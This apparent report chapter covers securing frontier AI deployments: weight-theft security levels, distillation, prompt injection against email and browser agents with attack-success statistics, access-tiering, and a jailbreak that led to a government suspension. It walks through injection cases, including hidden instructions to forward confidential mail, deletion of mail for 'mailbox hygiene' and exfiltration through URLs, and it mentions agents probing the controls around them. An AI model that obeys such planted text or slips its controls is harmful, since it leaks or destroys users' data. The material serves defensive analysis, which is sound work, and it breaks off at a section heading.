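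Despite the similar names, a model protected to ASL-3 does not necessarily meet RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders, including senior researchers with extensive access. Excluding such insiders matters because RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a major risk, and bribery scores 4 for OC3 attackers. Anthropic can defend the narrower promise as more honest than one it could not keep. A deployer using ASL-3 in its own threat model has to add the attackers it excludes.

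Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends security roughly equal to SL2 for models that could give significant help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. The developer therefore assesses what a model can do before deciding which thieves to defend against. This makes sense because more useful models attract more capable thieves, but SL2 would not stop a criminal gang from stealing a model that helps with weapons.

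The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, asks developers who sign it to name the attackers their security is meant to stop. They have to consider outsiders without state backing, insiders and any other attackers they expect. Naming the attackers makes it harder for a developer to use a phrase like "industry-leading security" to hide which ones it has excluded, but it doesn't show that the security measures work.

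### Checking a claimed level

Outsiders have little means of checking a developer's claim that it has reached SL3, and the developer has good reasons to keep details of its defences secret. RAND also says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so two companies could claim the same level with quite different protections.

Some of the requirements in these levels are easier to check. RAND's SL3 includes security requirements that the US government sets for contractors, and its SL4 includes the strictest requirements of FedRAMP, the government's scheme for approving cloud services. Outside assessors already inspect companies under such schemes. They could examine a developer's systems confidentially and publish only the level, the attackers covered and any exceptions. However, inspections under general security rules don't test whether an interface prevents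 researchers from copying weights. To test that, assessors would have to attempt a theft, and RAND's SL4 includes manual and automated attempts to extract the weights.

Passing an inspection is weaker evidence of security against states than against criminals, because inspectors can check the locks but can't easily confirm that nobody with a key works for a foreign intelligence service. Compliance can also become a goal in itself, and RAND acknowledges that a fixed list may distract an organisation from its particular weaknesses. Outside inspection would still be better than self-declaration, especially up to SL3, where experts broadly agree on what inspectors should look for.

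### Why protection against states takes years

RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic cited this judgement when it explained why it could not promise the highest protections on its own. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach that level.

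The most detailed plan so far comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the preparations that take longest. They want developers to have the option of SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the draft, though contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

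A company has to start early partly because it must plan its secure rooms before construction. Everyone who works with the protected models would do so in rooms based on those where American agencies handle secret intelligence. These rooms have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals, and normally no windows. Staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind them. Such features are hard to add to an ordinary office or data centre.

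The weights would sit in "weight enclaves", small isolated parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Staff could not write and run code there interactively, and every program would need to be tested and digitally signed before it could run. AI models could still run research experiments, but in confined environments outside the enclaves. Each enclave would occupy a single building, and large data transfers between enclaves would use encrypted physical media. Developers who train one model across several distant data centres might have to change or abandon that method.

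The chips also need redesigning. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI processor to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around it. They note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for part of this protection, and that commercial chip makers do not claim their chips can withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so developers must request them while the next chips are still being designed.

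Staff vetting may be the hardest part for a private company. The draft has five grades of sensitivity, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher grade. Only people with the highest grade could enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a state. If it can't, governments would have to share information about candidates or create new legal powers.

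Data entering the protected network may contain instructions or examples designed to corrupt the models inside, a problem that money alone won't solve. The draft requires developers to hold and screen incoming data first, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker. An isolated network could therefore protect the weights from direct copying while a corrupted model inside it carried out sabotage.

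Even if all of this succeeds, the models most worth stealing may exist before the buildings are ready. Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard mainly for a company whose AI is close to fully automating AI research, and OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. RAND normally recommends completing one level before spending heavily on the next, but says developers can begin measures with long lead times in parallel.

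### Protecting research know-how

A thief can also steal the knowledge of how to build a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended RAND's method to this knowledge, estimate that better techniques halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, whereas stolen know-how is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it. But that person can use it in every later model. Know-how is also much harder to contain, because the weights are a huge file, while an important technique may fit into a few sentences. Even an idea as valuable as the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most large language models, is simple enough to leak in a phone call.

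Twenty experts helped identify and assess 44 routes for stealing know-how. Most come from the earlier list, but six are new, including drawing information out of employees in conversation, learning from former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. An internal coding assistant can also reveal one team's secrets to another if it has access to both teams' work.

The main way to protect know-how is to divide it so that few people have all of it. At the second of the five security levels, a team shares sensitive work only with people who need it. The third level adds formal compartments, each with its own access list, and the fourth uses encryption to separate the compartments. At the fifth level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

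A developer can choose different security levels for its weights and its know-how. It might protect its weights to SL4 and its know-how only to SL2 if it believes that thieves mainly want the weights. But stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to create them.

### The cost to research speed

Researchers make progress partly by talking to colleagues, trying unfinished code and combining ideas from different projects. Strict security interferes with all of these. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the lowest two security levels for protecting know-how to cause little disruption, the third to cause noticeable inconvenience, and the upper two to change how a company works. Experts who wanted strong protection and their critics mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong protection would be a heavy burden. They disagreed about whether the protection justified that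 burden.

A developer would need to estimate how much new security measures would delay its work, how much they would reduce the chance of theft, and how much of its lead a theft would erase. As a simplified example, suppose the measures would set it back by 10 percent of a year's progress, or about 36 days, and a theft would erase a one-year lead over its rivals. Considering time alone, the measures are worthwhile if they reduce the annual chance of theft by more than 10 percentage points. They would be worthwhile if they cut the chance from 30 to 15 percent, but not from 8 to 2 percent.

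This calculation leaves out harm to other people. If the stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon, a reduction from 8 to 2 percent might be well worth 36 days, but most of the benefit would go to the public, while the company would lose the time. A company that considers only its own lead will tend to do too little to secure the model. A company can also do too much, especially at the highest levels, where experts disagree about how much some expensive measures reduce the risk. For those measures, it makes sense to start with preparations that keep the option open and postpone the restrictions that slow daily work.

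### Copying a model through its answers

A rival without access to a model's weights can still copy it through distillation, which means training a substitute on the model's answers. The copy is usually imperfect, but it can gain valuable abilities at a fraction of the original cost, and it may lack the original's safeguards. Storing the weights in isolation does not prevent distillation, because the rival collects the answers through the service that customers pay for.

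RAND scored distillation at 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3 and OC4, and 3 for OC5. Its experts agreed that the scores for attacks specific to AI were very uncertain, and later events suggest the distillation scores were too low. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is correct, well-funded companies can do this on a large scale without a state's resources.

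RAND's SL3 includes a limit on queries from one account. In the case Anthropic described, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. A limit low enough to stop the copying would have affected many honest users. The developer therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or similar questions arriving at the same time, and make new accounts harder to obtain.

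Anthropic responded partly by tightening checks on the kinds of account that the copiers had most often abused. In September 2025, it had already barred companies majority-owned from China and other unsupported regions, citing distillation among its reasons. Developers can also reveal less in each answer, such as by withholding the model's detailed reasoning or the probabilities it assigns to possible words. However, this makes it harder for honest customers to check the model's work. These limits make copying harder, but a service that gives useful answers to the public will always provide some material for imitation.

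### Protecting the assistant's weights

The assistant's developer expects OC3 and OC4 thieves in all three settings, which suggests it needs SL4. Whether SL4 is worth the cost depends on the model. If people can already download an equally capable model, a thief gains little, and the developer might settle for SL2 or SL3 to protect its business. If the model could give dangerous help, the developer needs SL4 in place before the staff pilot begins.

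The pilot can make the weights easier to steal if engineers in a hurry put a copy on an ordinary test server, since a thief could take that copy instead of attacking the well-protected original. The developer should run the pilot from the same protected storage it plans to use for the public service. Public release adds the risk of distillation, since anyone with an account can start collecting the model's answers to train another model.

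The foreign ministry may ask to run the assistant on its own computers so that its cables never leave the building. The ministry would then hold a copy of the weights, and the developer would depend on the ministry's guards, administrators and suppliers to keep that copy from being stolen. The developer could deliver the model in sealed hardware that answers requests without revealing the weights, but makers of commercial chips do not yet promise protection against a state that can take the chips apart. The developer could instead give the ministry a less capable model, whose theft would do less harm.

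## Limiting agents that read attackers' text

An attacker only has to send the email assistant an email to manipulate it, whereas a thief who wants to copy a model's weights has to get into a guarded computer or recruit someone with access to one. The assistant is an agent, meaning a model connected to tools that let it act as well as answer, and it reads whatever arrives in the inbox. An agent that browses the web reads text from anyone who can publish a page, and one that searches shared folders reads text from anyone who can save a file there.

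An agent's potential attackers are the people who can write to the sources it reads, however trustworthy its user is. Any foreign intelligence service can put text in front of a loyal official's assistant if it reads mail from the public, whereas an outsider first has to reach one of the official's colleagues if the assistant reads only documents by five of them. The official's job matters indirectly, because attackers will put more effort into an email to a minister's office than into one to a student.

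### How planted text becomes an action

Anthropic gives an example similar to the invented assistant. A user asks an agent to read her recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email looks like a supplier's inquiry but also contains instructions, in white text she can't see, to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. The model receives her request and the emails as one long text and treats the planted instructions as part of its task. It then forwards the emails, which the mail system allows because the agent is logged in as the user. She gets the drafts she asked for and may notice nothing wrong.

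Security engineers have solved a similar problem, SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into ordinary web forms and the database ran them. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such separation, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it. He expects that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, and he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that outsiders can always trick it into misusing its authority. OpenAI conceded the same month that the problem may never be fully solved, according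 to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### How attack rates shaped a launch

Anthropic's browser extension, which lets its Claude models click, type and navigate for a user, shows how a developer can widen access as measured attack rates fall. Before the first launch, in August 2025, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In one, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without checking with the user. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that 23.6 percent of attacks succeeded without the new defences and 11.2 percent with them.

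Anthropic judged an attack success rate of 11.2 percent too high for a general release and ran a pilot with 1,000 subscribers. It asked for testers whose work was not safety-critical or sensitive, blocked financial sites and some other categories, and had Claude ask for confirmation before it published content, made a purchase or shared personal data. Anthropic had measured the attack success rates in a more autonomous mode, so users who read the confirmation requests had some protection that those rates did not reflect. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, a blog post on the launch, Willison (2025) repeated his expectation that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed".

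| Release | Who could use it | Attacks in the test | Success against the model alone | Success with the new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Everyone on the Max plan | An adaptive program with 100 attempts per environment, against Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, after the release of Opus 5 | Everyone on a paid plan | Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, against Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

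The rates in the table come from different tests, so they don't measure a steady improvement. By 2026 no attack in the original evaluation succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, and the company replaced it with a harder one. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that on the harder test, attacks succeeded 16.7 percent of the time against the older Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. Anthropic had widened access that month based on a 1.4 percent rate for the same model. The comparison is rough because Anthropic changed the model's settings and the grading along with the attacks, but the gap is large enough that a deployer should always ask which attacks a low rate refers to.

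The 2026 release also no longer requires Claude to get approval for every action, because a classifier compares each planned action with the user's request and blocks any that don't match. Together with probes that scan incoming text, this classifier stopped every test attack that reached Opus 5 and all but 0.3 percent of those that reached Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Anthropic says the successful attacks were all in low-severity scenarios.

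### What other tests found

An agent's exposure to attack depends heavily on its task. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attacks failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a computer's graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. A deployer with these results could reasonably let the model edit code unsupervised but refuse to let it operate an employee's desktop.

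Gray Swan, a security company, has tested several generations of models with strong attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. Repeated attempts helped less than they would have if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, so some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others. Opus 5 did considerably better in a later Gray Swan test, in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8.

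The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 2.3 percent on the success rate of similar attacks. The result is weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

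Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and major developers as partners. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes a three-week bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them, with their surrounding software. This kind of test is closer to what a deployer needs because the tools and filters around a model affect the result as much as the model does.

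Deployers who use other companies' models often have less data on how well those models resist prompt injection. VentureBeat compared documents up to May 2026 and found that Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of agent work, with rates for repeated attempts in several tests. OpenAI published a single score for one kind, based on known attacks, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. A deployer without such figures would have to run its own tests or assume that attacks will succeed.

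### Attacks outside the laboratory

In a survey by Darktrace (2026), 32 percent of organisations reported a prompt injection attack. Darktrace sells security products, and the figure doesn't show how many of the attacks succeeded or how much harm they did. David C writes that people regularly report prompt injection in working systems, and Anthropic trains its defences partly on attacks found by monitoring real use. Attackers are clearly trying the method, but these sources don't provide a success rate that a deployer could use to estimate harm.

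Organisations may also miss successful attacks. When an attacker gets an agent to forward a document, the log records an authorised program using an authorised account. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government agencies from five allied countries warn that such records can look legitimate and delay detection. They also say that intelligence about threats to agents is still immature and that industry reports concentrate on people who misuse AI platforms. David C suggests logging the agent's inputs and tool use, because attackers usually need several tries and failed tool calls may reveal them early.

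### Keeping three abilities apart

A deployer who can't bring the attack rate to zero can still reduce what a successful attack achieves. An attacker can use an injected instruction to steal a document only if the agent can read text from outsiders, reach private data and send information out. Stanfield IT calls this combination by its common name, the "lethal trifecta". The law firm Mishcon de Reya recommends a related "Rule of Two", under which an agent has at most two high-risk capabilities in one session. Removing any one of the three abilities from the email assistant prevents this kind of theft, but it also makes the assistant less useful to the user.

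| Ability removed | What the assistant can still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outsiders' text | Search private files and send documents | Help with incoming mail and web research |
| Reaching private data | Read a message from outside and answer it | Replies that draw on earlier mail or documents |
| Sending information out | Read mail, search files and write drafts | Automatic sending and live web searches |

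An agent can send information out without using email. For example, it can leak a password by opening a web page whose address contains the password, since the page's owner can read the requested address. An assistant that can draft emails but not send them therefore still has all three abilities if it can freely load web pages.

Preventing theft doesn't prevent other kinds of damage. The agent that deleted its user's mail didn't need to send anything out, and a planted sentence can distort a summary even if the agent has no tools. The deployer should therefore also remove tools the task doesn't need. An assistant that finds documents doesn't need to delete them, so its user loses very little if it can't.

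David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger can't search the user's files, so the assistant shouldn't be able to search them while it reads the stranger's email.

This rule also blocks useful tasks, such as answering a client who emails to ask for a copy of a signed contract. The user wants the assistant to read the request, find the contract and send it, but an attacker wants it to take the same steps with a different document. The user can get some of the convenience back by naming the document and the recipient herself. Ordinary software can then restrict the assistant to those choices whatever the email contains, but she has to read the email first.

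### Asking a person, or building walls

Requiring human confirmation lets an agent keep all three abilities but slows it down. The six agencies recommend approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. They want system designers or operators, never the agent itself, to decide which actions need approval. An agent that has just read a hostile email can't reliably judge whether its next step is risky.

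An invented example illustrates how much user approval might reduce fraud losses in the public version of the assistant. Suppose it has a million users, each receives one hostile email a month, and 0.3 percent of those emails succeed, at an average cost of $200. The losses come to $7.2 million a year, far above the developer's chosen fraud limit of $1.5 million. If users had to approve every outgoing message and caught nine attacks in ten, the losses would fall to $720,000. If they caught only half, the losses would be $3.6 million. To stay within the limit without approval, the developer would need a success rate of about 0.06 percent. By the 3/n rule, about 4,800 attacks in a row would have to fail to support a claim that the rate was that low.

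The benefit of requiring user approval depends on whether people read what they approve. A user who sees fifty requests a day will probably start approving them without reading, so the developer should require approval only for sending, sharing and deleting. Each request should show the real recipient and attachments, taken directly from the mail program. If the model writes the description, an attacker who controls the model can make a theft look routine.

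Isolation limits the damage even if nobody is watching the agent. The deployer runs the agent in a closed environment that can reach only approved addresses, with passwords that expire when the task is done. This works well for narrow, predictable jobs but badly for research, where the user may not know in advance which sites the agent will need. Isolation can also fail. In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised, the NCSC published interim advice warning that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC therefore also wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately.

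### Stricter modes for likely targets

A single product can offer different limits to different users. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting for people who expect advanced attacks, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. OpenAI considers the setting unnecessary for most users. It introduced the setting for enterprise and similar plans in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

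Lockdown Mode mainly restricts how ChatGPT can send information out. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so it makes no live request that could carry a secret to an attacker. The mode also limits or turns off images in answers, file downloads, live connections to other services, Deep Research and Agent Mode, which lets ChatGPT carry out tasks by itself. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold even if the model follows injected instructions. A hostile page could still distort an answer, because the model reads the stored copy.

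These limits remove much of an agent's usefulness. Administrators can restore some of it by choosing which apps and which actions within them remain available. Each exception may reopen a route for stolen data to leave, and an administrator who lets the agent send email again gives up much of the protection.

An optional mode also depends on people knowing that they are targets. A minister may turn it on while a junior aide with access to the same folders leaves it off, and an attacker would then email the aide. It makes more sense to assign the mode by what an account can access than by its owner's rank.

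### What governments advise

The six agencies are more cautious than the companies selling agents. CISA (2026), the American civilian cybersecurity agency, announced their joint guidance on 1 May. In it, the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information. They advise starting with little access and autonomy, and adding more only as continued testing supports it. They also advise considering whether a simpler tool would do the job, or whether the task is needed. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice and recommended that a person review and approve an agent's actions.

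Measured attack rates have fallen since the May guidance, but in August, after the release of Opus 5, the NCSC still advised against relying only on a model's built-in safeguards. Even if the rate is low, David C writes that a task may not be a good use for a language model if the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk. A shopper may accept a small chance that an agent orders the wrong shoes because she can return them, but a ministry may not accept the same chance of leaking a cable, since it can't take the cable back once a foreign government has read it.

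Taken literally, the agencies' advice would keep agents away from most confidential work, including tasks where a well-isolated agent might be safer than a hurried employee. But the agencies leave organisations to classify each action by its likely impact and whether it can be undone, so deployers have some room to separate the safe parts of a sensitive job from the dangerous ones.

### Configuring the assistant

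The invented assistant can use the same model in all three settings, with different permissions.

| Setting | What it may read | What it may do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pilot | The tester's inbox and one project folder | Search and draft freely; send to colleagues after approval | Testers send all outside mail themselves |
| Public release | The inbox and folders the user selects | Search and draft freely; send or share after approval | A few seconds for each message, and no unattended work |
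| Foreign ministry | Public correspondence only, at first | Summarise and draft, with no sending and no live web access | Officials search the cables and send replies themselves |

In the pilot, the developer can leave out staff who handle payroll or legal disputes, much as Anthropic looked for testers without sensitive setups. The assistant should have only the file permissions of the person using it. Otherwise the disgruntled employee could get documents he can't open himself by asking the assistant for them, without any injection.

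The public version faces fraudsters and organised gangs, so the developer should turn off live web access while the assistant has private files open. Users who handle other people's secrets, such as lawyers and journalists, could choose a stricter mode in which the assistant can't send anything. The developer could later stop requiring approval for low-risk actions, such as accepting a meeting with a known colleague, if repeated tests by strong attackers support the change.

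If the ministry later wants help with its cables, it could run a second assistant on a network with no connection to the first assistant's. The second assistant would be unable to send anything out, and officials would carry requests between the two by hand. Even then, the archive will contain letters from foreign governments and attachments from outside, any of which could hold planted instructions. A disloyal official could also plant instructions in a shared file. The ministry would have to mark each document's origin, keep outside material away from the second assistant where it can, and have officials check important summaries against the original cables.

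## Choosing who gets access first

A deployer can also reduce misuse by choosing who may use a system, without changing the system itself. In the fraud example, the invented email assistant exceeded its harm limit of $1.5 million a year largely because 2,000 professional fraudsters could open accounts. If identity checks stopped 60 percent of their attempts, the harm they added would fall from $2.4 million to $960,000. Including the amateurs and gangs, the total would be $1.46 million, just under the limit.

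The real benefit would probably be smaller, because identity checks mostly stop attackers with little money or patience, and those who get through are likely to be more capable than average. Vetting also doesn't protect against hostile emails or theft of the model's weights.

Developers often give vetted users a version with fewer safeguards, which makes any attacker who gets access more dangerous. In the fraud example, the assistant raises an amateur's chance of success by 0.5 percentage points with safeguards and by 3.7 points without them. Releasing a version without safeguards to vetted users would therefore do less harm than releasing a version with safeguards to everyone only if vetting stopped more than about 86 percent of the amateurs' attempts.

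### Five steps from staff to the public

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer checks | Who could still misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | Employment, need for access, what staff do with the model | A disloyal employee, or an intruder in the company's network |
| Named partners | Organisations the developer picks | How many people depend on them, and how well they protect their own systems | An insider at a partner, or a state that breaks into one |
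| Verified professionals | Anyone who applies and passes | Identity, account security, purpose, legal promises | People with false or stolen identities, and real professionals with bad intentions |
| Restricted public version | Anyone with an account | Each request and answer, and patterns of use over time | Anyone who finds a jailbreak |
| Full release | Anyone with an account | Compliance with ordinary usage rules | Anyone |

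The developer mainly checks people on the first three steps and requests on the fourth. Requests alone are often ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. A programmer who wants to repair them and an intruder who wants to exploit them might type the same words. A filter that checks only the request will either help the intruder or obstruct the programmer, but a developer who knows who is asking can treat them differently.

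Even after full release, the developer can close accounts or withdraw the model, unless people have already downloaded the weights. It can also offer one model at several stages of release at once, with different safeguards at each stage.

### Why defenders might get stronger tools first

Security researchers use the term "differential access" for deliberately favouring defenders when deciding who gets a model first. The argument for it is that attackers have other options if a developer withholds a model that is good at hacking. They can use open-weight models slightly behind it, steal a better one or, if they work for a state, build their own. Defenders who obey the rules have fewer alternatives. A developer that keeps its model from everyone because it considers only how criminals might misuse it may therefore leave hospitals and software companies weaker relative to their attackers than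 before.

Under differential access, the developer also asks which defenders could use the model safely and how many other people they protect. If the model has modest abilities, the developer can promote and even subsidise wide use. It becomes more selective as the model becomes more dangerous, and gives the most dangerous abilities to only a few trusted organisations. A company that maintains a widely used operating system would get access early, because one repair protects all its users. A small water utility matters a great deal to its town but may have nobody who can run the model or keep the account secure, so it might do better with a security supplier that uses the model on its behalf. In the strictest arrangement, the developer or a government keeps the model to itself and carries out simulated attacks for organisations that request them.

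The argument for giving defenders access first depends on them using it to repair flaws before attackers gain similar capabilities. A defender who knows about a flaw but hasn't repaired it is still vulnerable.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic thought it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could repair important software. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations.

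Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

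Most of these counts come from the partners themselves. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and had outside security firms check many of the results. The figures for this scan cover flaws of high or critical severity.

| Stage of the open-source scan by 22 May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| Human experts had checked them | 1,752 |
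| The experts confirmed them as real | 1,587 |
| The experts confirmed them as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had repaired them | 75 |

About 91 percent of the checked flaws were real, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. The number of repairs is low partly because the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before publication had not ended, and Anthropic probably missed some repairs that maintainers made without announcing them. But many maintainers are volunteers. Several told Anthropic they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to repair.

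At first, confidentiality agreements also limited how much other organisations could learn from the partners. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic relaxed these terms the month after the launch. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The new partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

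Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and warned that some might release them without adequate safeguards. OpenAI came close much sooner with GPT-5.5, which it released in late April. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported on 7 May that, in recent tests, GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. The Glasswing partners' lead over users of other companies' models was therefore a matter of weeks in raw ability, though longer in practice because the public version of GPT-5.5 refused much of this work.

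### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Claude Fable 5, which had the same underlying model and much stricter safeguards, to the public. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release. It later said it had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch.

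According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, when classifiers detect a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. A restricted public version therefore lets outsiders test the safeguards, but they learn less about what an attacker could do after getting past them.

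On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order included the company's own foreign employees and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. According to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, several accounts describe the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

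Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A user's internet address gives a rough location at best. The order barred a French engineer working in Texas but not an American working in Paris, and only identity documents would tell them apart. Anthropic's other models remained available.

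The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had induced the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile users could do the same. InfoQ (2026) quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release as soon as possible.

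Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers almost nothing new. When it repeated the tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It also argued against withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak, because applying that standard generally would stop nearly all new releases.

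If Anthropic's tests are right, this jailbreak provided almost no uplift, so suspending the model did little to protect anyone from it. The government could still reasonably worry that a model with one known bypass had others, as KataGo did. But every model tested so far has had some bypass, so this worry alone is not enough to decide which models to withdraw. The public account of the tests comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in the result.

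The government let Anthropic restore access in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. At that point, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft criteria are how much ability a jailbreak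 adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can use it and how easily others can find it. The Amazon finding would apparently have scored very low on the first criterion.

Soon after the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Collecting passports from hundreds of millions of people would be expensive, attract thieves and exclude people who lack documents. Collecting them from a few thousand vetted users is much more practical. A developer that records these users' nationality in advance could comply with a similar order without cutting off all of them. In late June the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions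 on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

### OpenAI's levels of cyber access

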